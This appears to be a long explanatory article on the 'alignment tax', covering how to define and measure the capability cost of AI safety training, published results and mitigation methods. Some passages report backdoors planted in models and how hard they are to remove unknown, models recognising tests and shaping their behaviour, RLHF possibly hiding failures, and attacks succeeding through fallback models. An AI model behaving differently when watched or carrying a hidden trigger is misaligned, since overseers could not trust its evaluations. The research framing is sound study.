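The fixed cost passes easily. Leike's description of InstructGPT nearly fits this pattern, since the same work would have served for a much larger model. The square-root cost also passes, although alignment costs ten times as much for the $10 billion system as for the $100 million system.

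The proportional cost fails because its share of the budget never shrinks. Checking every answer with a second model could produce this pattern if the second model had to grow with the first. In the last row, alignment costs little for the small system but would use up the whole budget of the $10 billion system. Well before that point, developers would have to stop making larger systems, find another method or give up on alignment.

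Leike's percentages are not directly comparable with the shares in this table, because he measured the extra cost against the unaligned baseline and Christiano measured it against the total. An overhead of 100 percent is half of the total, and an overhead of 30 percent is 30/130 of the total, or about 23 percent.

Christiano's strict test is useful for choosing research directions but less useful for deciding what to build next year. A method with a fixed cost of $1 trillion would pass even though nobody could afford it, while one that always took 0.1 percent of the total cost would fail even though few developers would object to paying that much. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post said amplification aims for an overhead of perhaps 10 percent. If that overhead never shrank, amplification would fail the test even after reaching its goal.

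Total cost is also an imperfect stand-in for power, because systems can become more capable without becoming more expensive. And the formula omits delay, which could rule out a method even if it took only a tiny share of the budget.

### Which baseline?

Suppose a pretrained model scores 60 on a benchmark. Its developer trains it to follow instructions, which raises the score to 70, and then gives it safety training, which lowers the score to 67. If the developer had used that last stage to improve abilities instead, the model would have scored 74.

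The safe model has a tax of 3 points compared with the instruction-trained model. The tax is minus 7 points compared with the pretrained model, so alignment seems to have helped, and 7 points compared with the model the developer gave up. This last comparison is closest to Christiano's idea of the tax, but it is also the most expensive because somebody has to train the extra model.

Researchers measure the tax from different starting points. Leike compared aligned models with pretrained ones, and Sun and colleagues did so in their formula, though not in their experiments. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses instruction-trained versions of Llama and Qwen models as its reference. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that started from a reasoning model,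 one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model has more reasoning ability to lose, so its tax is not directly comparable with that of an ordinary chatbot.

The survey also defines the "safety tax" as the performance that a model will "inevitably sacrifice" when developers fine-tune it on safety data. This definition assumes a loss of performance, when experiments should determine whether there is one. Sun and colleagues' subtraction is better in this respect because it can give a negative number.

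### Which capability?

Even with a fixed baseline, one method can have different performance taxes on different tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) applied the same kind of preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, to a small model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on three tasks. Performance stayed within 5 points of the original on extracting information, fell a little on producing structured data, and fell severely on a routing task. An average of the three would describe none of them well, and a paper that tested only extraction might have reported no tax.

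Standard benchmarks can also miss whole kinds of ability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), aligned models did better than base models on common benchmarks but worse at tasks that require unpredictability, such as games in which a player has to choose moves at random to avoid being exploited. The paper suggests that losing at such games might even be good for safety, since an AI system is most likely to use the skill of playing unpredictably in competitive and possibly deceptive situations. A developer would then have to decide whether to count the lost ability as part of the alignment tax or as a benefit of alignment.

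The way researchers run a test can affect the score more than alignment does. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) measured the effect of a prompt that told a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, changes in formatting altered the score by much more than the prompt did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found a similar problem with compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. One measure of how strongly a model favoured good answers over bad ones differed by a factor of up to 3.4 between the compressed and uncompressed versions. A difference of a few points between the scores in two papers may therefore have nothing to do with their alignment methods.

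### How much alignment does the tax buy?

A method can have a low tax because it is efficient or because it hardly changes the model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested a method with an adjustable strength. Raising the setting from 0 to 2 increased a Qwen2.5 model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 56.37 to 61.05. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 17 points, from 82.22 to 65.50. The same change in setting raised a Llama 3.1 model's TruthfulQA score by a little more, from 54.29 to 61.07, but lowered its GSM8K score by only about 2 points, from 57.01 to 54.74. The method's tax therefore depends on the model as well as the strength setting.

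*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) divides the side effects of training by the improvement it produces. The paper studies how training a model towards one value, such as honesty, shifts the other values it expresses. The same calculation works for lost capability. A method that raises a safety score by 10 points and lowers ability by 2 points loses 0.2 points of ability for each point of safety gained. A method that raises safety by 2 points and lowers ability by 1 point loses less ability overall, but it loses 0.5 points for each point of safety gained.

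The ratio helps compare two methods that make improvements of similar size, but it can mislead otherwise, because the last few points of safety may carry a much higher tax than the early ones. It also becomes unstable when the improvement is close to zero. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together with how well a model fits people's preferences. With all three scores, a developer can see the trade-off directly and decide how much safety to aim for.

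There is no direct measure of intent alignment, and no ratio can make up for that. Published figures for the tax measure what is given up to get a better score on some test. The tax for a system that really is trying to do what people want could be much higher.

In a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Vivek Hebbar showed how widely the tax might vary for AI systems that are safe, general and, at the high end, far better than people at most things. At one extreme, aligning such a system takes less than 0.001 percent extra compute, which is too little to worry about. In the middle, the extra compute is between 1 percent and 100 times the baseline. An aligned system might also need between 100 and 10²⁵ times as much compute as an unaligned one, or nobody might know how to build one with any realistic amount. Hebbar counted these last two cases as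 alignment being unsolved, since it isn't much use to call the extra compute a tax if no one could ever supply it.

### Who is charged for the research?

The measured tax also depends on whether it includes the research behind a method. Leike suggested that all the alignment research community's work could count as part of the development tax on highly advanced AI. If researchers found a solution that kept working however capable AI became, finding it would be a one-time expense. He did not think this expense belonged in the budget of current systems, which could be made more aligned without such a solution.

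Suppose the research costs $1 billion and applying the result to a new model costs $5 million. If the first model bears the whole research cost, its tax is $1.005 billion. If the research cost is spread over 100 models, the tax is $15 million per model. If the researchers publish the method for free, a company deciding whether to use it faces a tax of only $5 million, but a funder deciding whether to support the research still has to count the full $1 billion.

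## How large has the tax been, and can it be negative?

Measurements of the performance tax range from a modest gain in ability to a loss of almost half. The result depends on the model's size, what the safety training teaches it, and how much safer it becomes. Much of the evidence concerns refusals, so it is more informative about the tax from safeguards than about the tax from intent alignment.

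### Early results on model size

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, researchers at Anthropic tested one of the easiest alignment methods available. Two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers put this text, about 4,600 words long, before each task they gave the model, and the model mostly responded in the same way. They tried this on seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training.

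On two sets of Python programming problems, the added text made the smaller models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The researchers thought the text confused the smaller models. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, models of every size did slightly worse.

The method also requires the model to process 4,600 extra words each time somebody uses it. To avoid this, the researchers trained versions of the two largest models to behave as if the conversations were already in their input. People who compared the two kinds of model preferred the ones with the full text about 53 percent of the time, so removing the text reduced quality very little. The researchers warned that more intensive alignment methods might still carry a large alignment tax.

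In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a more intensive method. They paid workers to converse with a model that offered two answers at each turn. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer so that training could discourage it. The researchers then trained reward models on these choices and used them for RLHF.

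They then compared the trained assistants with the original models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language. Small models showed what the paper calls "severe 'alignment taxes'". The 13-billion and 52-billion models got better at zero-shot tests, in which a model sees only the question, and stayed level on few-shot tests, in which it first sees some solved examples. The paper calls the improvement an "alignment bonus". The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

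Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. This figure is rough, since Anthropic's series had no model between 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They also warned that researchers who worked only with small models could draw the wrong conclusions about alignment.

A few solved examples show an untrained model what kind of answer to give, and the aligned model did no better than an untrained model that had them. Training therefore seems to have produced the bonus by making the large models more likely to use abilities they already had. The same training also improved models that already specialised in programming, and Bai and colleagues similarly presumed that it had made those models better at following instructions.

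The bonus measures the effect of all the training combined, compared with a raw model. Within that training, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. The bonus does not show that harmlessness carried no alignment tax, because a company that cared only about sales might have trained for helpfulness alone.

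Still, the result surprised anyone who expected alignment to damage every model, especially as OpenAI's InstructGPT had regressed on some public benchmarks. Bai and colleagues concluded that developers had "little reason" to release models without alignment training.

### Refusal training in reasoning models

A much larger loss appeared three years later in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Other developers had trained all three from the same ordinary model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions to difficult problems. This improved their reasoning but also made them more likely to answer harmful questions.

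The researchers safety-trained each model on one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they created, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of thinking and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning about harmful questions. Each model went through 1,000 examples five times.

They measured harmfulness as the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that received harmful answers. The table compares this with accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of science at about doctoral level. Before any reasoning training, the ordinary Qwen model scored 40.4 percent on GPQA and gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of the harmful questions.

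| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |
| | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy on GPQA by about 15 points each for DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B and by about 23 points for s1.1-32B. That left all three no better on the test than the ordinary model they came from. Across GPQA and two mathematics tests, s1.1-32B's average score fell from 63.4 to 32.5. On one of the mathematics tests, the 30-problem AIME competition, it solved 4 problems instead of 12.

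SafeChain reduced accuracy less, and on DeepSeek32B by only one point. The SafeChain paper had reported that the dataset could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this. LIMO32B had the worst tradeoff, losing eight points of accuracy without becoming any safer.

These models were well above the 10 billion parameters at which Bai and colleagues had found a bonus, so size alone does not prevent a large tax. The content of the training probably matters more. Bai and colleagues rewarded helpful answers as well as harmless ones, whereas DirectRefusal contained only refusals. It also showed the model 1,000 examples of thinking briefly and then stopping, although the model needs to think at length about mathematics. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning to refuse from that of learning to think less.

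The development tax, by contrast, was tiny. Training took about ten minutes on eight specialised chips with DirectRefusal and about fifteen with SafeChain. A procedure that halved the model's reasoning score therefore added very little to the cost of training.

### Comparing methods at the same level of safety

These results don't show which method has the lower tax, because the two methods didn't make the model equally safe. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's GPQA score by 7 points and DirectRefusal lowered it by 23, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the questions after SafeChain, compared with 0.8 percent after DirectRefusal. To compare the taxes, a researcher would have to train with each method until the model reached the same safety target, such as harmful answers to 5 percent of the questions, and then measure how much capability it had lost. SafeChain might need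 much more training to reach that target, or might never reach it.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) builds this comparison into its definition of the **alignment burden**, which is the amount of some resource that a method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The resource might be compute, the number of training examples or the number of failures that somebody has to correct. It can also be lost capability, in which case the burden is a performance tax measured at a fixed level of safety. A good target also limits needless refusals, so a model can't pass by refusing everything.

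Canale then asks how the burden grows with the model. For each kind of risk, he proposes the formula

B(N) = a × N^α

where N is the model's size or some other measure of its capability, a sets the starting cost, and α is the exponent that determines how fast the cost grows. If the total budget grows in proportion to N, alignment takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1, a constant share when α equals 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. This is very close to Christiano's test for growing costs. Canale estimated the exponents and did not assume them.

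Different risks can have different exponents, which makes forecasts unreliable. Suppose one risk costs 10 × N^0.5 to correct and another costs 0.1 × N^1.2. At N = 1 the second risk is only 1 percent of the total of 10.1, and at N = 100 the total is about 125. Extending that trend to N = 10,000 would predict a cost of about 1,550, but the true cost would be about 7,300, most of it from the second risk. Canale proves that whenever costs add up in this way and the exponents differ, a trend fitted to small models will underestimate the cost for larger ones.

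He made two sets of measurements and preregistered both, meaning that he fixed the method of analysis and the rule for interpreting the results before he saw them.

The first used public data on Pythia models of eight sizes, from about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to classify text. An attacker adds strings of characters to the text to fool the classifier, and the defender trains the classifier on examples of these attacks until at most 10 percent succeed. On a spam-detection task, the compute needed for this grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. It fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

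The original researchers trained their small models for more rounds than their large ones, which may have exaggerated the advantage of size. The training method also mattered, since no model of any size reached the target when the training used a weaker kind of attack.

For the second set, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models himself, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. He gave each model more examples until it met the target, provided that its score on a general knowledge test stayed within two points of its starting score. He studied false answers, a tendency to agree with the user, and stated dispositions, such as whether a model says it would seek power or resist correction. He also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, in five models of up to 14 billion parameters.

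| Problem to correct | Exponent for compute | Compute needed by a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3 times as much |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.89 | 8 times as much |
| Backdoor, phrase known | 1.01 | 10 times as much |
| Backdoor, phrase unknown | Could not be estimated | Unknown |

Only the first two rows passed his test for a shrinking share, because the uncertainty in the others was too large. Even those two are less reassuring than they look. When he left out the models below 7 billion parameters, the exponent rose to 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions, and it may have been close to 1 for the very largest models. Larger models also started with fewer false answers, so they had less to correct. When he instead set the target at halving each model's own starting error rate, the exponent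 for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

A problem can become more common as models get larger and still be fairly easy to correct. Before any correction, the smallest model agreed with the user's stated view 61 percent of the time and the largest 96 percent, but the larger models generally did not need more examples to fix this.

The backdoor results matter most for intent alignment. When the defender knew the trigger phrase, between 128 and 256 training examples removed the backdoor from a model of any size. When the defender did not know it, 4,096 examples of general safety training removed the backdoor from only one of the five models. The setup was artificial because Canale put the backdoor in a frozen part of the model, which the safety training could counteract but not edit. Even so, the amount of training needed to remove a known fault can be a very poor guide to the amount needed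 to remove one that nobody has found.

Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. His experiments measured the compute needed to correct a model while limiting its loss of capability, so the exponents describe part of the development tax, not the performance tax. The exponents also leave out the work of finding problems and checking that a correction worked. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, evaluation took 45 to 71 percent of his computing time.

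### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Developers rarely release the same model with and without its protections, but Anthropic comes close. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Approved organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

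When Fable's safeguards flag a request, they often send it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude products send flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A customer therefore gets the stronger model for most work but may get a weaker one for work that looks dangerous.

That page gives scores for both versions on only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research. Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. The 0.7-point difference may well be chance. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and Anthropic's table gives no margin of error for these scores either.

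An earlier version had a larger gap. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the September release, reports Anthropic's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, a difference of three or four tasks. Each score had a standard error of about two points, so the gap is only moderately convincing on statistics alone. But Anthropic attributed it to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened. paddo points out that none of the 66 tasks was about cybersecurity, so customers were losing performance on work the safeguards were not meant to affect.

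It would be wrong to conclude that the safeguard cost fell from 5.1 points to 0.7 between the two releases, because the benchmarks are different. Nor does either number describe a typical customer. If the safeguards redirect a share f of the tasks, the average loss is

f × (the stronger model's score on those tasks − the weaker model's score on them)

Suppose they redirect a tenth of the tasks to the weaker model, which would score 20 percent on them where Mythos would score 70 percent. The average score across all tasks falls by 5 points, but the entire loss comes from the redirected tasks, where the score drops by 50 points. A security researcher might find the product nearly useless, while a novelist might never notice the change.

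This is roughly how Anthropic described Fable 5, the version it released in June 2026. Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its safeguards did not intervene, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported outside tests in which the fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100 percent. Several organisations said they could not fully evaluate the model.

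The public scores for version 5.2 are missing where safeguards are likely to reduce performance most. Anthropic gives Mythos's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks (76.3 and 89.6 percent) and a protein-design test (85.1 percent), but none for Fable. A low Fable score would also be hard to interpret, because safeguards are meant to stop criminals from finding software flaws, and the lost points are an alignment tax only when the user is a legitimate researcher.

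None of these figures measures an alignment tax, because Fable and Mythos went through the same alignment training. For this reason, Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as aligned as Mythos 5. Measuring the tax would require comparing Mythos with the best model Anthropic could have made from the same resources without that training.

The safeguards can make the product slightly less aligned. According to paddo, Anthropic's system card for version 5.1 says Fable scored a little worse than Mythos on alignment because the weaker fallback models answered some requests Mythos would have refused. In one test of whether attackers could hijack the system, every successful attack on Fable came through a fallback model, and none of the 2,826 answers Fable gave itself led to one.

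### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), an essay on LessWrong, argues that researchers should look for alignment methods that make AI systems more capable, rather than settle for a tax of zero. If a technique removed the danger and improved performance so much that nobody could compete without it, even a company that did not care about safety would have to use it.

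The essay's main example is RLHF, which makes chatbots less likely to produce dangerous or offensive answers and also makes them much more useful. GPT-4, for instance, was far more useful than its base model. According to the essay, all the leading AI companies adopted RLHF, including some that seemed to care little about alignment, which is good evidence that they expected a net benefit from it. Bai and colleagues' alignment bonus, measured by benchmark scores, supports the same point.

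Other examples are more speculative. The essay suggests that building something like empathy into an AI system could make it both safer and better at working with people. It also says OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, showed that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using that method.

Several commenters thought RLHF had the wrong kind of success, because it rewards whatever human judges prefer, and they prefer helpful answers as well as harmless ones. One commenter argued that if the judges were told to consider only helpfulness, the model would probably become even more capable. Training for harmlessness would then carry a positive tax, hidden by the overall gain from RLHF. Another pointed out that spending money on alignment has a cost whenever a company knows a cheaper way to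 get the same increase in capability. The essay's writers replied that an alignment technique might be the cheapest way to get some abilities.

The first two objections can be put more generally. Suppose a developer may build any system at all, aligned or not. The aligned systems are among its choices, so the best system it could build is at least as good as the best aligned one:

tax = value of the best system of any kind − value of the best aligned system ≥ 0

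Measured this way, the tax can be zero but never negative. It can be negative only when measured against something worse than the best alternative, such as a raw model or whatever the developer would have built if alignment researchers had never invented RLHF. These comparisons are still useful, because alignment research can lead a company to a better product that it, and perhaps its competitors, would not otherwise have found. But once everybody knows the technique, a careless developer can use the profitable part and leave out the rest.

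One commenter distinguished three meanings of "alignment tax" that apply beyond RLHF. The first is how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI (a system powerful enough to reshape society) than the nearest dangerous one. The second is how much harder it becomes to develop the kind of AI people are likely to build if it has to be safe. The third is how much the average alignment effort reduces AI's usefulness. This last quantity can be negative while the other two are positive, and the commenter thought it far too hasty to call that situation optimistic.

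For example, suppose the nearest safe system is 12 years away and the nearest dangerous one is 10 years away. Alignment researchers then invent a technique that makes all AI systems more useful and speeds up the whole field. The safe system is now 10 years away and the dangerous one is 7. Measured by average usefulness, the technique has a negative tax, because it brought better products sooner, including the safe system. But a careful project now needs a lead of three years instead of two.

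The essay acknowledges that making AI more useful does not by itself make the safe system easier to reach than the dangerous one. The hope was for techniques whose gains in ability cannot be separated from their gains in safety, so that companies pursuing the most capable system would move away from dangerous designs. RLHF is a weak example because the two seem fairly easy to separate. One commenter noted that the same method could train a system to remove spam or to write it, depending on what the judges reward. An inseparable technique would be much more valuable, but the essay presents its candidates as early, unproven ideas.

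The commenter who raised spam also argued that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse because it teaches a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which may hide the failures researchers most need to see. The commenter added that RLHF makes AI more profitable, which attracts more investment in building it. The writers replied that companies were going to push ahead anyway, and that models without RLHF would explain how to make bombs or anthrax to anyone who asked. These claims can both be true, since a technique may reduce misuse now but make later misalignment harder to detect.

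### Alignment windfalls

An alignment windfall is a related idea that concerns a company's profits instead of a model's abilities. It is an investment that a company expects both to help align transformative AI and to make money within about 3 to 12 months. RLHF qualifies because it is expensive at first but produces a much more valuable product. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 trained only to be helpful, found it completely amoral. At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI would have had trouble selling that version to the public, even with high benchmark scores.

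A safety measure can therefore impose a performance tax and still produce a windfall. It might lower a benchmark score by two points but increase profits by preventing a scandal or by attracting skilled employees who want to work for a careful company.

Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, offers its own product as an example. The product divides a research task into small steps, solves each separately and combines the results. Users can check the steps, and they will pay for this because their reputations depend on accurate answers. The same transparency might help people supervise more advanced systems. But Elicit has a commercial interest in this argument, and a method that suits literature reviews may be too slow or limited for other work.

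The idea's short time horizon is both its strength and its main limitation. Companies are likely to adopt a safety measure that pays for itself within a year, provided they know about it. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a danger that will appear only in far more capable systems, since it may bring in no money until then.

### The price of alignment in more capable systems

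All these measurements estimate the tax for making current models behave better on current tests. The tests can be misleading even for current models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how often Anthropic's models recognise that they are being tested. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, reviewers found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped its behaviour, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

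These figures do not show that the models were hiding bad intentions. A model might recognise a test and behave as it otherwise would, or even worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of how much its models' behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that information, we cannot assume that two models with the same safety score are equally safe, and comparing their taxes "at a fixed level of safety" may only hold fixed how well they behave during tests.

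The problem gets worse as models become more capable. It is easy to check whether a model refuses to help build a weapon, but much harder to check whether a system that can outthink its supervisors is trying to do what they want. The methods that produce refusals today may not produce systems that try to do what their supervisors want. If other methods are needed, the ten minutes it took to train a model with DirectRefusal can't be used to estimate their alignment tax.

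Current models may also be safe partly because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, that part of their safety adds nothing to the alignment tax, but it will weaken as the models improve. None of these measurements shows how much replacing it would add to the tax.

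## How can research lower the tax?

A language model uses the same parameters for everything it does, so training it to behave safely can damage its other skills. Most research on lowering the tax is about preventing this damage. Researchers have mixed old training data in with the new, averaged a model's parameters from before and after alignment, blocked parameter changes that would harm other skills, and rewritten the safety examples. Others have moved part of alignment training into pretraining.

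### Why alignment training damages other skills

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, a program measures the model's error, called the loss, on some examples. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased on its own. Moving the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss.

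Each step of safety training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss on safety examples, regardless of the effect on other tasks. If one parameter helps the model both to refuse a request for a weapon and to translate French, changing it may improve the refusals but worsen the translations. The safety examples contain no French, so later steps don't repair the damage. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

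*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked this process in a 3-billion-parameter model. As RLHF raised the model's reward, it got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common sense improved at first and then declined. A developer could limit the damage by stopping early, but the model would then be less aligned.

Forgetting probably explains only part of the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun et al.) focuses on forgetting but also lists badly chosen data, poorly calibrated refusals and benchmarks that are sensitive to small changes. If safety data teaches a model to refuse innocent questions, for example, preserving its ability to speak French won't fix that.

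### InstructGPT and the return of old data

OpenAI encountered an alignment tax while building InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers trained GPT-3 using answers that about 40 contractors wrote and ranked. The contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, but the model did worse on several public benchmarks.

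During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. The drop in scores therefore came mostly from teaching the model to follow instructions, which is closer to intent alignment than teaching it to refuse is.

The researchers' remedy was to keep showing the model pretraining text during reinforcement learning. They trained it to maximise

average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

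Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The probability of the answer is π(y|x) under the model in training and π₀(y|x) under the model before reinforcement learning, so the β term penalises drifting from earlier behaviour. The last term, which is new, rewards the model for still predicting a passage of pretraining text, z, and γ sets the strength of that reward.

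The table shows scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included some solved examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

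Adding pretraining text to RLHF removed the performance loss on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. It helped less when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained with RLHF alone scored 13.1, and the model also trained on pretraining text scored 15.2. A model trained only on the contractors' written answers scored 15.8, so most of this loss probably arose before reinforcement learning began.

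Increasing β would have been simpler, since it needs no extra data. But raising it to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model did not fully restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

Adding the pretraining text doubled the training time. Even so, training the largest InstructGPT model took only about 1.6 percent as much compute as training GPT-3. OpenAI thereby replaced most of a performance tax with a small development tax. Ouyang and colleagues called this good news for RLHF as a "low-tax alignment technique".

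### Averaging the old and new models

Many developers can't copy OpenAI's remedy because they start from a model whose pretraining data is secret. Lin and colleagues found that a much simpler method often works better. They took each parameter's value before RLHF and its value after RLHF, and calculated a weighted average:

θ_average = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

The recommended weight on the post-RLHF model is α = 0.2, so a parameter that was 1.0 before RLHF and 2.0 afterwards becomes 1.2 in the averaged model. The method needs no further training, so a developer can try several values of α on a finished model.

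Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and ability than nearly all the alternatives tested, including stopping early and penalising large changes to the parameters. Mixing in four times as much pretraining text as alignment data did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. That text was only about 0.03 percent of the pretraining data, which may be too little to cover every skill.

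The researchers suggest that averaging works because the two models rely on partly different clues, so a model that combines them is less likely to fail. Averaging should help most in the early layers, which handle basic features that every task needs, such as word meanings. When the researchers averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved.

They therefore divided the network into three parts and gave each its own α, choosing the combination that best preserved the aligned model's behaviour. On Zephyr-7B-β, an aligned model from another developer, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's answers also beat GPT-4's 9.3 percent of the time, up from 8.1 percent. These gains are small, and the comparison has no unaligned baseline, so it does not show how much of the tax remained. Lin and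 colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the tax.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

Averaging mixes the good and bad effects of training after the fact. Orthogonal gradient projection, the method Sun and colleagues propose, corrects each step as it happens:

1. Choose a few examples of each ability to protect and compute the gradient for each ability. The researchers used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
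2. Convert these gradients into directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.
3. Compute the safety gradient g and subtract the part of it that lies along those directions: g̃ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂ − …
4. Update the model using g̃ instead of g, and recompute the directions every few steps.

The dot product g · u multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters and one ability to protect, with the gradient u = (0.6, 0.8). The safety gradient is g = (1, −2), and the step size is 0.1. Ordinary training changes the parameters by −0.1 × g = (−0.1, 0.2). For a small step, each loss changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with the step:

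Ability loss: 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.10

Safety loss: 1 × (−0.1) + (−2) × 0.2 = −0.50

The model gets safer but less able. Since g · u = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, the corrected gradient is (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), and the new step is (−0.16, 0.12):

Ability loss: 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0

Safety loss: 1 × (−0.16) + (−2) × 0.12 = −0.40

The model keeps four fifths of the safety improvement without losing ability.

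The method also removes the overlap when keeping it would have helped. If the safety gradient were (2, 1), the ordinary step would lower the safety loss by 0.50 and the ability loss by 0.20. Projection would lower the safety loss by only 0.10 and leave the ability loss unchanged.

Sun and colleagues compared projection with earlier methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model for safety in two stages, first on example answers and then on preferences between answers. StrongReject tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, IFEval whether it follows precise instructions, SimpleQA whether it answers short factual questions correctly, and MMLU its general knowledge. Higher scores are better on all four.

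| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Averaging and general data recovered some ability but lost much of the safety. Projection kept the safety and restored almost all the lost ability to follow instructions, although the MMLU score fell slightly further. It worked less well on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, where ordinary safety training lowered the IFEval score from 67.3 to 43.3 and projection restored it only to 57.7.

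Projection raised the Qwen model's "average gain" across ten tests from 34.0 to 42.7 percent. This number is misleading because it averages percentage changes, which can be huge when the starting score is tiny. About 7.5 points of the increase come from SimpleQA, where the model went from answering 0.5 percent of questions correctly to answering 3 percent.

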